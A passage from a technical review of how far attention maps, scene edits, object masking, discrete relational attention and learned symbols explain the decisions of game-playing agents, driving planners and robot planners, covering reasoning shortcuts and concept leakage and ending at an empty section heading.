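Reinforcement learning researchers have often interpreted saliency maps causally without testing that interpretation. These maps, which include attention maps, highlight the parts of the screen that supposedly matter to a game-playing agent. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed papers that use saliency maps and found 46 claims based on them in 11 papers. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and three had further experimental support. Nine of the 46 were based on attention maps, and none of those had such support.

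Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind. They used versions of Atari games in which they could change the game state itself, so the agent still saw a normal screen. For each altered state, they computed three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring parts of the image, and masking objects.

The first hypothesis was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the maps are bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways. If the brightness meant that the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the tunnel should have been about equally bright in its new position. Instead, it was dimmer after a shift to the left and brighter after a shift to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the wall did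 not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's location, so we cannot infer from the map that the agent aims at tunnels. It may still do so, because the experiment measured only the map and not the agent's aim.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The agent's play did depend on the score, so the maps had highlighted something relevant, but they were almost no help in predicting which changes to the score would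 do harm.

Measurements did not support the third hypothesis, that enemies near the player are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them, although it seemed true to people watching the game. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance from the player had no consistent relationship with its saliency, and moving enemies closer or further away barely changed their saliency.

These agents used convolutional networks without attention, so the results do not measure how misleading attention maps are. They do apply to the inference that a bright region is the reason for a decision, because that inference is the same for every kind of map. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test them.

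### Editing the scene in PlanT 2.0

Such experiments are much easier when a planner's input is a list of objects, since deleting or moving a vehicle only means editing a few numbers. The effect of an edit is measured by how far the plan moves, or by how much one part of it, such as the planned speed, changes. Deleting an object tests whether its presence matters, moving it tests whether its position matters, and changing a single attribute isolates the effect of that attribute.

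Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz used this approach in *PlanT 2.0* to look for flaws in a planner they had built on the original PlanT. The new planner learned from a different rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, on harder traffic scenarios, and its input covers up to 100 metres ahead instead of 30. Traffic lights are now among the objects, so they no longer affect the output by a route that bypasses attention. A road map and the speed limit have their own tokens. The output comes from 28 tokens, one for each of 20 path points and 8 timed waypoints, instead of from a single CLS token, so PlanT's relevance score has no direct equivalent.

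The paper and its supplement report no attention weights or maps for PlanT 2.0, so they neither confirm nor contradict the published maps of PlanT. They also do not show whether a map would have revealed any of the flaws. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez later studied attention in PlanT 2.0.

PlanT 2.0 is a strong planner by the usual measures. It had a driving score of 92.4 on the Bench2Drive benchmark, where the expert scored 97.0 and the best earlier learned planner in the comparison scored 91.9. On the long official validation routes, which include many difficult scenarios, its normalized score was 28.6 and the expert's was 61.6.

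The clearest flaw involves construction sites. Each site in the training scenarios has a traffic warning sign with cones behind it, and the planner normally steers around both. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a site into the opposite lane, the planner still made the manoeuvre for a site in its own lane. It also changed its path when they put the site beside the lane on the right. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign in the lane, the planner did not react. The cones evidently trigger a learned manoeuvre that depends little on where they are.

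An attention map that highlighted the cones would have correctly identified what caused the manoeuvre here. But it would have reassured viewers for the wrong reason, because they would naturally assume that the planner was avoiding an obstacle in its way. Identifying the right object does not show which of its properties the plan depends on.

In other scenarios, the car has to wait for oncoming traffic before it can pass an obstacle. PDM-Lite starts to turn only when the road is clear, so in the training data, a car that had already turned could always continue safely. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand in four such scenes while oncoming traffic still blocked the way. In all four, the planned speed jumped to regular driving speed at a rotation of around 10 to 15 degrees, even though the oncoming vehicles were still in the input. The input describes objects relative to the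 car, so rotating the car changes all their coordinates together, and no single object in an attention map corresponds to the cause.

In a third case, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. The planned speed correctly falls as the distance between them shrinks, but below 6 metres the planner predicts regular driving at 36 km/h, which leads to a collision. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, in which the speed of the planner's car determines when the parked car sets off. If the planner brakes too early, the parked car sets off late, which never happened in the training data.

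The planner's behavior sometimes had causes other than objects on the road. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner does not receive the car's current speed, and they think it infers a high speed from a high limit. In another scenario, the car repeatedly hit a roadside fence while avoiding oncoming vehicles, because fences are not part of the planner's input. An attention map could not show the fence or reveal that it was missing from the input.

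These results come from a few scenes, and the paper does not report how often each flaw occurs. Within those scenes, the causal evidence is strong because only the edit changed. The explanations that attribute the flaws to training data are more tentative. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles and expert behaviour, but they did not retrain the planner on such data to see if the flaws disappeared.

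### What an edit can establish

If an edited scene is unlike anything in the training data, a network's output there may reveal little about its behaviour in ordinary scenes. Atrey and colleagues make this criticism of saliency methods that blur or mask pixels, since no state of the game would produce such an image. The scene with a warning sign but no cones has a milder version of this problem. It shows that the sign alone is not enough to trigger the manoeuvre. Testing whether the sign contributes anything in an ordinary scene would require removing the sign and keeping the cones, but the published examples do not include that edit.

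An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a fat-hand intervention and give the example of teleporting the player, which also changes the player's relation to everything else. Similarly, deleting the car ahead at the junction also clears the lane and leaves a gap in front of v4. In real traffic, the driver of v2 might react to that gap, but the edited list leaves v2 where it was. The result shows how the planner responds to a particular list, which is what an explanation of the planner needs, but it may not predict what would happen on the road.

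The result also depends on which distances are tested. Moving the parked car from 10 metres to 8 would have suggested that PlanT 2.0 handles it correctly, but moving it from 7 metres to 5 reveals the failure. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the threshold by varying the distance continuously and plotting the planned speed.

Redundant causes are harder to test for. In the earlier case of two stopped vehicles blocking the lane, a necessity test can miss both. Keeping only one of them may leave the planner braking just as hard, and a sufficiency test would then rate each as fully sufficient. Deleting both shows that together they cause the braking. A scene with 20 vehicles has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. An attention map can help choose which combinations to test first, which is the exploratory use that Atrey and colleagues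 recommend.

### Leaving objects out before planning

Designers can also build a planner so that some objects cannot affect the plan. Jain and Wallace saw promise in networks that select a few inputs and discard the rest, and described the selected inputs as responsible for the output "by construction". The guarantee is actually narrower. Such a planner has the form

f(S) = g(S restricted to m(S))

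where S is the scene, f(S) is the plan, m selects objects and g computes the plan from them. Given the selection, nothing outside it can affect g. But g may make no use of some selected objects, and an excluded object can still influence the selection, since m usually examines the whole scene.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation*, built a planner of this kind called Flax. A robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and on the way it can push heavy boxes and push or lift light ones. Classical planners struggle with large mazes because the number of possible states explodes with the number of entities, which here include both boxes and positions. Flax therefore gives the symbolic planner a smaller task, which it constructs in three steps:

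1. A graph neural network, which passes information along the relations between entities, gives each entity an importance score between 0 and 1. Flax first keeps those with at least 0.81. If the planner finds no valid plan, Flax lowers the threshold by a tenth and tries again until the time for this step runs out.
2. Flax solves an easier version of the full task from which it has removed all the light boxes, and adds every entity in the resulting rough plan.
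3. Two rules restore consistency. If a position is in the selection, so is any box on it, and if a box is in the selection, so is its position.

In one Flax example, the network selects three positions and a box, but the planner cannot solve the reduced task. The rough plan adds the missing position p20, and the rules then add the box standing on it. The planner then finds a solution, which Flax checks against the full task.

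On average, Flax solved 86.6% of tasks within the time limits. An earlier system that relied on the neural scores alone solved 71.6%, and the classical planner solved 57.8% using all the entities. However, excluding entities lowered the success rate on the easiest small mazes, where the classical planner solved every task and Flax solved 95.9%.

In Flax, an excluded box cannot appear in the plan or affect the search that produced it, but it can still affect the outcome. The graph network processes all the entities together, so the excluded box may have changed the scores of others. If the box stands in the robot's way, the final check will reject the plan. An included entity may be irrelevant, since the second step adds some entities only because they appear in a plan for an easier task. The plan itself is therefore a better list of the objects involved than the selection is.

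Masking applies the same idea to images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) present OCCAM, which detects the objects on an Atari screen and blackens every pixel outside their bounding boxes. OCCAM's "attention" keeps every detected object, without ranking them or learning which ones to keep, so the masked image cannot be used to tell which object led to an action.

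OCCAM guarantees that the blackened background in the current frames cannot affect the current action, but the background may still have shaped the agent during training. In the game Riverraid, an agent with masked images could not see the river, yet it scored 7,939, about the same as an agent with full images. When Blüml and colleagues changed the river's course, the masked agent's score fell to 2,904, while the other agent's fell only to 6,689. They suggest that the masked agent had learned the river's layout by playing.

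The guarantee can cover an attribute as well as an object. In *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues compare masks that keep each object's appearance with binary masks that replace it with a plain block. In Boxing, recolouring the fighters reduced the average score from 93 to 45 with the masks that keep appearance. With binary masks, which contain no colour, the score stayed at about 94.

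OCCAM's results also include an object that stayed in the input but was unnecessary. Agents trained on full images of Pong often track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The agents trained with masks also had the opponent's paddle in their input, but still scored the maximum of 21 points when Blüml and colleagues hid the paddle.

### Scaling attention with a learned score

A softer approach multiplies the attention on each object by a learned score. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) does this in an agent called STICA. Like SOLD, STICA represents images as slots and learns from imagined futures. One transformer chooses the action and another estimates the value of the situation. Each produces its result from a target token, much like PlanT's CLS token. A small network gives each object k a "causality score" p(k)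 between 0 and 1.

The scores enter through a matrix that encodes which tokens may influence which. Multiplying it out gives three factors for the ordinary attention weights:

- from the target to object k: p(k)
- from object i to object j: p(i)p(j) + (1 − p(i))(1 − p(j))
- from any object to the target: 0

Each row is then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the target has the junction weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the scores are 0.9 for v2 and 0.1 for the other vehicles. The new weights, excluding the target's weight on itself, are 0.22, 0.72, 0.03 and 0.03, so the crossing vehicle, v2, now has most of the weight.

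A score of exactly zero would stop the target from receiving information directly from an object, but the information could still reach the target through another object. If p(k) is 0 and p(j) is 0.5, the factor from j to k is 0.5, so object j can take in information about k in one layer. The factor from the target to j is also 0.5, so the target can receive that information in the next layer. The combined factor is 0.25 before rescaling. This indirect route is blocked only if every other score is exactly 0 or 1, which training does not require. An object's score also depends on its own features, so moving a low-scoring object can raise its score and change the action.

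Nishimoto and Matsubara use "causality" to mean dependency between tokens, not causality in the sense of causal inference. Their experiments support the design as a way to train better agents. STICA had an average return of 11.9 across eight navigation tasks, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, and removing the causal attention substantially reduced performance on the two tasks where they tried it. The maps also became more selective, and when the task was to press a green button, the value network attended almost exclusively to that button. But the main experiments remove parts of the network and never an object from the scene, so they do not establish that the button's score matches its effect on the action.

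In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) use the same mechanism in COMET, which searches through predicted futures before it acts. They keep the name "causality scores" but tell readers to interpret the scores as learned relevance weights, not as independently identified causal effects.

COMET's design justifies this caution. Before the scores apply, the slots pass through a shared transformer in which each slot attends to all the others, so the vector of a high-scoring object may already contain information about a low-scoring one. The scores also apply only to the networks that suggest actions and estimate values. The search relies on predicted next states and rewards as well, which COMET computes from all the slots without this scaling. An object with a score of zero could therefore change a predicted reward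 and, through it, the action the search selects. Vakhitov and colleagues list extending the mechanism to these predictions as future work.

COMET learned faster on average than the systems it was compared with, and it gave relevant objects higher scores in simple tasks with one target and several distractors. Its advantage was smaller when the agent had to push one object to a goal. The COMET paper suggests this was because the object's relevance there depends on a longer chain of causes than the mechanism captures. In some robot tasks, the encoder merged a cube and the background into a single slot, so the mechanism could not include the cube without the background.

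## Attention that yields discrete relations between objects

Logical rules need atoms that are true or false, but attention weights are continuous values, such as 0.61. Applying a threshold to the weights may keep a spurious link and drop the real one, as Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) explain in *SPARTAN*. A network with ordinary attention can use any object whose weight is above zero, and nothing stops it from giving irrelevant objects higher weights than relevant ones.

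A designer can instead make the weights discrete during training. *Discovering Predictive Relational Object Symbols with Symbolic Attentive Layers* (Ahmetoglu, Celik and colleagues, 2023) does this in Relational DeepSym, a network that predicts what happens to each block on a table when a robot arm moves one of them. Its attention weights are meant to be 0 or 1, so each weight is an atom relating two objects. Later systems plan with these symbols, but the network itself does not choose actions.

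### Codes learned from effects

Relational DeepSym has two predecessors. The original, *DeepSym* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2020), uses an encoder to turn a depth image of an object into a short binary code, and a decoder to predict the effect of an action from the code and the action. Because training only reduces the prediction error, the code tends to keep what matters for the robot's actions and lose the rest. With a two-bit code, spheres, cups and horizontal cylinders each had their own code, while cubes and upright cylinders shared one because they respond the same way when the robot pokes them.

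DeepSym handles only a fixed number of objects. *Learning Multi-Object Symbols for Manipulation with Attentive Deep Effect Predictors* (Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur, 2022) removed this limit by passing the codes through ordinary transformer layers. In one test, the robot moved a long stick 180 mm with a red cube on top. The network predicted that the cube would move 180 mm in the same direction, and the cube moved 176 mm. When the cube stood elsewhere on the table, the network correctly predicted almost no movement. The network had evidently learned that a cube travels with the stick under it, but that relation existed only in the graded weights of four transformer layers.

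### Weights that are on or off

In Relational DeepSym, the input for each object is its type and pose. An encoder turns this into a binary code zᵢ, and a second network turns it into a query and a key. The attention weights are

A = GumbelSigmoid(QKᵀ / √d)

The scores inside the brackets are those of ordinary attention, but a different function converts them into weights. A softmax would make the weights in each row sum to 1. Suppose b1 is at the top of a column with b2 and b3 below it, b4 stands apart, and one attention head represents "above". Ignoring its score with itself, b1 might score 3 with b2 and b3, and −3 with b4. The softmax gives weights of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.001. Adding another block to the column below b1 lowers the weights on b2 and b3 to 0.33, although b1 is still above both.

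A sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts each score separately. Here it gives 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, regardless of how many other blocks there are. An object can therefore have several relations or none, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1, even when an object is related to nothing.

The Gumbel step turns 0.95 into 1 or 0. Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, use the same function in a later system and write it as

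GS(x) = σ((x + g) / T)

where g is random noise and T is a temperature, which they set to 1. They round the result to obtain a binary symbol. The noise has a distribution that makes the rounded value 1 with probability σ(x), so a score of 3 gives 1 about 95% of the time and a score of 0 gives 1 half the time. A relation that flips at random spoils the predictions, so training pushes the scores that matter away from zero. Rounding itself has no useful gradient, because a small change in the score usually leaves the output unchanged. Training therefore uses the gradient of the smooth function instead.

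The next step combines information from different objects. For each attention head, the network computes

hᵢ = Σ over objects j of Aᵢⱼ m(zⱼ, a)

where a is the action and m is a small network that turns a code and an action into a vector. Relational DeepSym has four heads, so each object gets four such sums. The network joins them end to end, and a decoder converts the result into the predicted movement of object i. The sums are the decoder's only input. Even an object's own code reaches its prediction only if its weight on itself is on in at least one head. Nobody labels the relations; training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the squared error of the predicted movements.

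### Three blocks by hand

Suppose b1 rests on b2, b3 stands apart, and the robot lifts b2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let there be one head, let m return 1 for the grasped block and 0 for the others, and let the decoder multiply its input by 10 cm to predict how far a block rises. The weights are:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **b2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **b3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

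If R is the relation for this head, the matrix contains four true atoms: R(b1, b1), R(b1, b2), R(b2, b2) and R(b3, b3). The other five are false. The sum for b1 is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The sums for b2 and b3 are 1 and 0, so the network predicts that b1 and b2 will rise by 10 cm and b3 will not move.

Changing R(b1, b2) to false lowers the sum for b1 to 0. The network then predicts that b2 will rise and b1 will not move, as if they were separate. Changing R(b1, b1) to false has no effect, because b1 contributes 0 anyway. So a relation can be true without affecting a particular prediction.

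Zero weights support a firmer conclusion, because if Aᵢⱼ is exactly 0 in every head, the code for object j cannot reach the prediction for object i, whatever the decoder does. Ordinary softmax weights are never exactly zero, so they don't provide this guarantee. Like the guarantee for planners that leave objects out, this one holds only for the current selection, since moving b3 would change its key and might switch a relation on.

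The guarantee has a larger gap for relations to the grasped block. Attention is the only route between objects inside the network, but Relational DeepSym's input already gives every object's pose relative to the block that the robot is about to pick up. Each object's code can therefore contain a relation to that block without attention. Ahmetoglu and colleagues found that two of the four-bit codes, 1110 and 1100, were active for short blocks below the grasped one, and three others were active mainly for short blocks above it. If b1's code already records that b1 is above the grasped block, the decoder may predict that b1 will rise even when R(b1, b2) is false. The published experiments do not include switching single weights on and off, which would show how much the predictions depend on each relation.

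Relational DeepSym has only one attention step, so it avoids the indirect routes through other objects that several layers allow. SPARTAN, which predicts the next state of each object in a scene, has several layers, each with a binary mask over ordinary attention. Lei and colleagues therefore combine the masks much as rollout combines attention weights, adding the identity matrix to each and multiplying the results:

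Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

Here L is the number of layers, and Āᵢⱼ is the number of paths from object j to object i. Object j can affect the prediction for object i only if there is at least one such path. SPARTAN's training also minimizes the expected number of paths while keeping predictions at least as good as those of a fully connected model. Relational DeepSym has no such penalty, so useless relations can stay active. This may be why only one of its four relations has an obvious pattern. That relation activates only when two blocks line up along the table's y axis, which mostly happens when one is on top of the other. The other three activate for a wide range of relative positions.

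A researcher chose the name "aligned" for that relation based on a plot of the block positions that activate it. Whether the name fits is an empirical question, and the 1 in the matrix enters the sum whatever the relation is called.

### What discreteness gains and costs

To test Relational DeepSym, Ahmetoglu and colleagues simulated a UR10 robot arm at a table with two to four short or long blocks. In each trial, the arm grasped a random block at its centre or 7.5 cm to either side. It then released the block on top of another, or 7.5 cm to the left or right of it. They recorded 120,000 trials with two blocks, 180,000 with three and 240,000 with four, and pooled these into a fourth dataset. The networks had to predict each block's displacement just after the pick-up and again just after the release. The errors below are in centimetres, summed over the six displacement coordinates and averaged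 over five training runs.

| Blocks | DeepSym | Ordinary attention | Discrete attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22 ± 0.56 | 0.89 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| 3 | 3.06 ± 0.16 | 2.55 ± 0.09 | 1.67 ± 0.02 |
| 4 | 4.26 ± 0.68 | 2.75 ± 0.12 | 2.00 ± 0.04 |
| 2 to 4 | 2.38 ± 0.25 | 1.86 ± 0.12 | 1.35 ± 0.04 |

Relational DeepSym had the lowest error on every dataset. Its lead was smaller when the networks predicted the results of several actions in a row, because each prediction then starts from the previous one, including its errors.

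The lower error may not be due to the discrete weights, because the two attention networks also compute their weights from different inputs. The network with ordinary attention uses the binary codes, so it has only the information the codes have kept, whereas Relational DeepSym uses the full object features. Ahmetoglu and colleagues call this the most significant difference between the designs.

In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) trained Relational DeepSym's architecture with different functions for the codes and relations. The average prediction error was 3.34 cm with the Gumbel-sigmoid and 2.01 cm with a plain sigmoid, which allows graded values. Making the symbols discrete therefore made the predictions worse, so the improvement in 2023 probably came from computing attention from better inputs.

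Discreteness did help with planning. Dogangun and colleagues rounded the values from both networks to obtain symbols, built operators from them and ran the same planning program on each set. The operators from the Gumbel-sigmoid network solved significantly more problems. Dogangun and colleagues attribute this to more consistent symbols, because that network's training had already pushed the values towards 0 and 1. The values still need rounding, though, so a relation recorded as 1 in the symbolic state may have been 0.9 when the network used it to predict effects.

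### Turning relations into operators

Even when every relation is exactly 0 or 1, the values don't explain how the decoder uses them. In DeepSym, two bits and three single-object actions give 12 possible predictions, so a person can inspect them all. In Relational DeepSym with three blocks, the prediction for one block depends on 12 bits of object codes and 12 bits of relations (the block's row in each of the four attention heads). That makes about 17 million combinations for each action. Most of them never occur, but a table of those that do would still be too long for anyone to read.

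The original DeepSym approximated its decoder with a decision tree, which predicted the decoder's effect category with 94.8% accuracy. Each path through the tree became a probabilistic rule. The planner found a plan for 95% of 20 random tower-building problems, and execution succeeded for 70% of the 20. The system needed some hand-written predicates to count the blocks in a tower and track its height.

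Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Symbolic Manipulation Planning with Discovered Object and Relational Predicates*, bypass the decoder. They build operators from the recorded trials, using the network only to label what the robot observed:

1. The network converts the scene before and after each action into object codes and relations.
2. The system groups trials that have the same symbols before the action and the same kind of action.
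3. For each group, it keeps the most frequent symbolic result. The symbols before the action become the operator's preconditions, and whatever switched on or off becomes its effects.

The system replaces the particular blocks with variables and writes the operators in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input format for planning programs. Relations have names such as r0 and r1. To set a goal, the network converts a picture of the desired arrangement into the same symbols, and a program called Fast Downward searches for a plan.

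The planner uses these operators as its model of the world. They do not describe the network's decoder, which takes no part in the search. Because the relations determine which operators apply, switching a relation on or off in the starting state can change the plan. The relations are therefore better candidates for explaining a decision than in the 2023 system, where they contribute only to a prediction. However, the translation loses some relations, because when the system sets the goal, it treats relations between objects that are not touching as spurious and discards them. The network may well have used some of those relations to predict effects.

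More information is lost when different scenes share the same symbols. Suppose 100 trials begin with the same codes, relations and action. In 70, the released block stays on its target and r2 switches on. In the other 30, the block lands slightly off centre and falls. The operator keeps only the successful outcome, so the planner treats the action as certain to succeed. The symbolic state no longer contains the positions that would have distinguished the two outcomes.

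Dogangun and colleagues tested plans made with such operators. They generated each goal by making one to five random moves from a starting scene, and counted a plan as successful if every block ended up within 5 cm of its goal. The plans succeeded on 62.4% of problems with one move and 22.3% of those with five. Keeping all the observed results with their frequencies raised these figures to 71.7% and 28.9%. To do this, they created 100 versions of the operators, drawing one result per operator at random according to its frequency, and ran Fast Downward on every version. In the example, the block would stay in about 70 versions and fall in about 30.

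Many of the remaining failures occur because the robot explored at random and never recorded some of the transitions a plan needs, so no operator exists for them.

### A neural check on symbolic plans

Dogangun and colleagues added a second network to catch bad plans before the robot tries them. It has the same architecture as Relational DeepSym but uses plain sigmoids, shares no parameters with the first network and predicts movements in centimetres. The system checks the symbolic plans in order of how often they appeared across the 100 versions, using the second network to predict where each would leave the blocks. It executes the first plan whose predicted result is within 7 cm of the goal. If no plan passes, the system uses the second network to search directly through predicted block positions, without using the symbols.

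Plans that passed the check succeeded 94.2% of the time, and 90.9% of those it rejected would have failed. The complete system performed about as well as a search that used only predicted positions, but it was faster overall because symbolic planning solved about 60% of the problems in a few milliseconds each.

The improvement in planning makes the operators a less complete explanation. In one published example, the most frequent symbolic plan puts a pink block down out of line, so the check rejects it and the system uses the next plan. Both plans reach the goal according to the operators, and the system chooses the second because of the predictions of a network with graded weights. For problems that need the direct search, the operators do not explain the chosen actions at all.

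Kilic and colleagues' 2026 system keeps a closer link between the network and the plan, but it does not include relations between objects. Its network learns binary codes for objects and for the robot's movements. These codes have few enough combinations that the system can run the decoder on each one in advance and store the object's predicted movement at every time step. The planner then searches this table, so each step of a plan corresponds to an entry that a person can look up, and the entry is the decoder's exact output. Adding relations between several objects would quickly make the table too large.

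Other recent systems learn predicates for planning without reading them from attention. IVNTR, by Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), trains neural classifiers to determine when each new predicate is true. It solved 77% of unseen tasks on average, while most earlier methods solved fewer than 35%. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on IVNTR with UniPred, in which a large language model first proposes how each action should affect a predicate. For example, packing a toy should make "in the box" true of it. These proposals provide training labels for the classifier, and if the training error is high, the language model revises them. UniPred learned three to four times faster than methods that start from data alone. Its predicates start from an idea that a person could state, whereas r2 gets its English name only after training.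 In both cases, though, a neural network determines when the predicate is true.

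## Whether a symbol means what its name says

The rule "stop if there is a red light" explains a planner's decision only if its symbol for a red light responds to red lights. In many neuro-symbolic planners, a person names each symbol and a neural network determines when it is true. If the network marks RedLight as true for pedestrians, the planner can follow its rules exactly and the explanation for why it stopped can still be false.

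Grounding, the link between a symbol and the scene features that activate it, is often learned without direct supervision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design, in which a network converts an image into probabilities for several symbols and fixed rules convert these into an answer. The training data pairs images with correct answers but rarely includes labels for the symbols, which are expensive to collect. Training therefore favours any grounding that leads to correct answers.

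### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a car has two rules for stopping:

Stop ← Pedestrian

Stop ← RedLight

In probabilistic logic, the probability of stopping is the total probability of all combinations of symbol values in which at least one of these rules applies. If the network gives Pedestrian a probability of 0.2 and RedLight 0.9, and treats them as independent, the chance that both are false is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the result. A network that has swapped the symbols therefore fits the training data as well as one that has them right. Adding more scenes doesn't help, even if they cover every combination of pedestrians and lights.

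The swap matters once the rules change. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Suppose it must still stop for pedestrians:

| In the scene | Symbols after the swap | Usual action, swapped or not | Emergency action, correct symbols | Emergency action, swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | RedLight | Stop | Stop | Go |
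| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

An ambulance on an emergency call at a red light, with nobody on the road, would expose the swap. The correct action is "go", but with the symbols swapped the ambulance stops, and it drives on when there is a pedestrian on the road and no red light.

Marconato and colleagues call this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut. To define it, let g be the true state of the scene, here whether there is a pedestrian and whether there is a red light. Let α be the mapping from g to the network's symbols, and let β be the function by which the rules turn symbols into an action. If the grounding is correct, α is the identity, because the symbols match the scene. A mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if the network can learn it, it differs from the identity, and

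β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

This definition makes it possible to count shortcuts before training. The driving example has four states, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map them to symbols. To keep the usual actions correct, the empty scene must map to no symbols, while each of the three stopping states can map to any of the three symbol combinations that mean stop. That gives 3³ = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. One of the 26 is the swap, and another turns on only RedLight in all three stopping states.

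If the training data also covers emergencies, and the siren does not affect how the network reads the image, only three shortcuts remain. All three ground Pedestrian correctly and get RedLight wrong only when a pedestrian is present. When there are no shortcuts, systems based on probabilistic logic guarantee that, under some assumptions about the data, any network that fits the answers perfectly also grounds its symbols correctly. For larger tasks, a program called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts.

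The usual fidelity test cannot detect the swap, because the rules match the planner's action every time. The rules also produce that action, and the error is in reading RedLight as "red light". The flaws in PlanT 2.0 led to wrong plans in edited scenes, but a swapped symbol need not cause a wrong action until the rules change.

### Actions and symbols on driving data

Researchers have looked for reasoning shortcuts in BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from real driving videos. According to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), the dataset has 16,000 training frames with labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 symbols, such as a green light or a clear road.

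*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports tests of DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural network with probabilistic logic, on this data. Without symbol labels, DeepProbLog reached its F1 score for actions by relying on low-quality symbols. With symbol labels, the F1 score for symbols improved substantially, while the score for actions fell slightly. Choosing between the two versions by action score would therefore favor the one with less trustworthy explanations. Even with symbol labels, the network still treated different left-turn situations as the same by predicting that the relevant symbols were false.

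The symbol scores are uncertain because the labels in BDD-OIA are noisy. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows two frames with pedestrians. Only one has the Pedestrian label, because the pedestrians in the other did not cause the car to stop. A network that correctly detected the pedestrians in the unlabeled frame would lose points. In another frame, the label for a rider makes sense only given the preceding frames, which the network does not receive.

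Synthetic scenes avoid some of these problems. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduces SDD-OIA, which has the same actions, symbols and rules as BDD-OIA but uses computer-generated 3D scenes. Researchers can control which combinations appear in training and keep others, such as the ambulance scenario, for testing.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) uses SDD-OIA to test a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text. The model's accuracy on the symbols was 0% before training on symbol labels and 37.33% afterwards, or 31.92% on scenes unlike the training data. In another experiment, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the symbols of VLC, a neuro-symbolic system, and accuracy on the symbols and the driving task fell together. Random symbol errors therefore affect a planner's actions, whereas a reasoning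 shortcut is a systematic error that still lets the rules produce the right actions.

### Extra information in soft values

A symbol can respond to the right thing and still carry more information than its name suggests, which is called concept leakage. This can happen when a network passes on a soft value, such as a probability, instead of true or false. Suppose RedLight is 0.02 on empty roads and 0.05 on crowded ones. Both values mean there is no red light, but a later layer could learn to brake at 0.05. The explanation "no red light" would then be true but omit the reason for braking.

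*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts an early demonstration with handwritten digits. One network learned only two symbols, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and another had to use those two values to tell whether the digit was odd or even. For a 7 or an 8, both symbols are false, so their true values do not help. The soft values still contained information about the answer, because images of different digits produce slightly different probabilities of being a 3 or a 4. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that such leakage grows with the number of symbols, even if the symbols are random.

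*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task by the inequality

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Y is the correct answer, C is the symbol's true value, Ĉ is the network's value for it, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage exists if the network's value reveals more about the answer than the true value does. A symbol can also leak information about other symbols.

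High accuracy on the symbols therefore doesn't rule out leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that a model cannot leak if it learns its symbols separately from the task and passes on only values rounded to true or false. Rounding doesn't prevent the swap of pedestrians and red lights, though, which can also happen with binary values.

### Remedies and their costs

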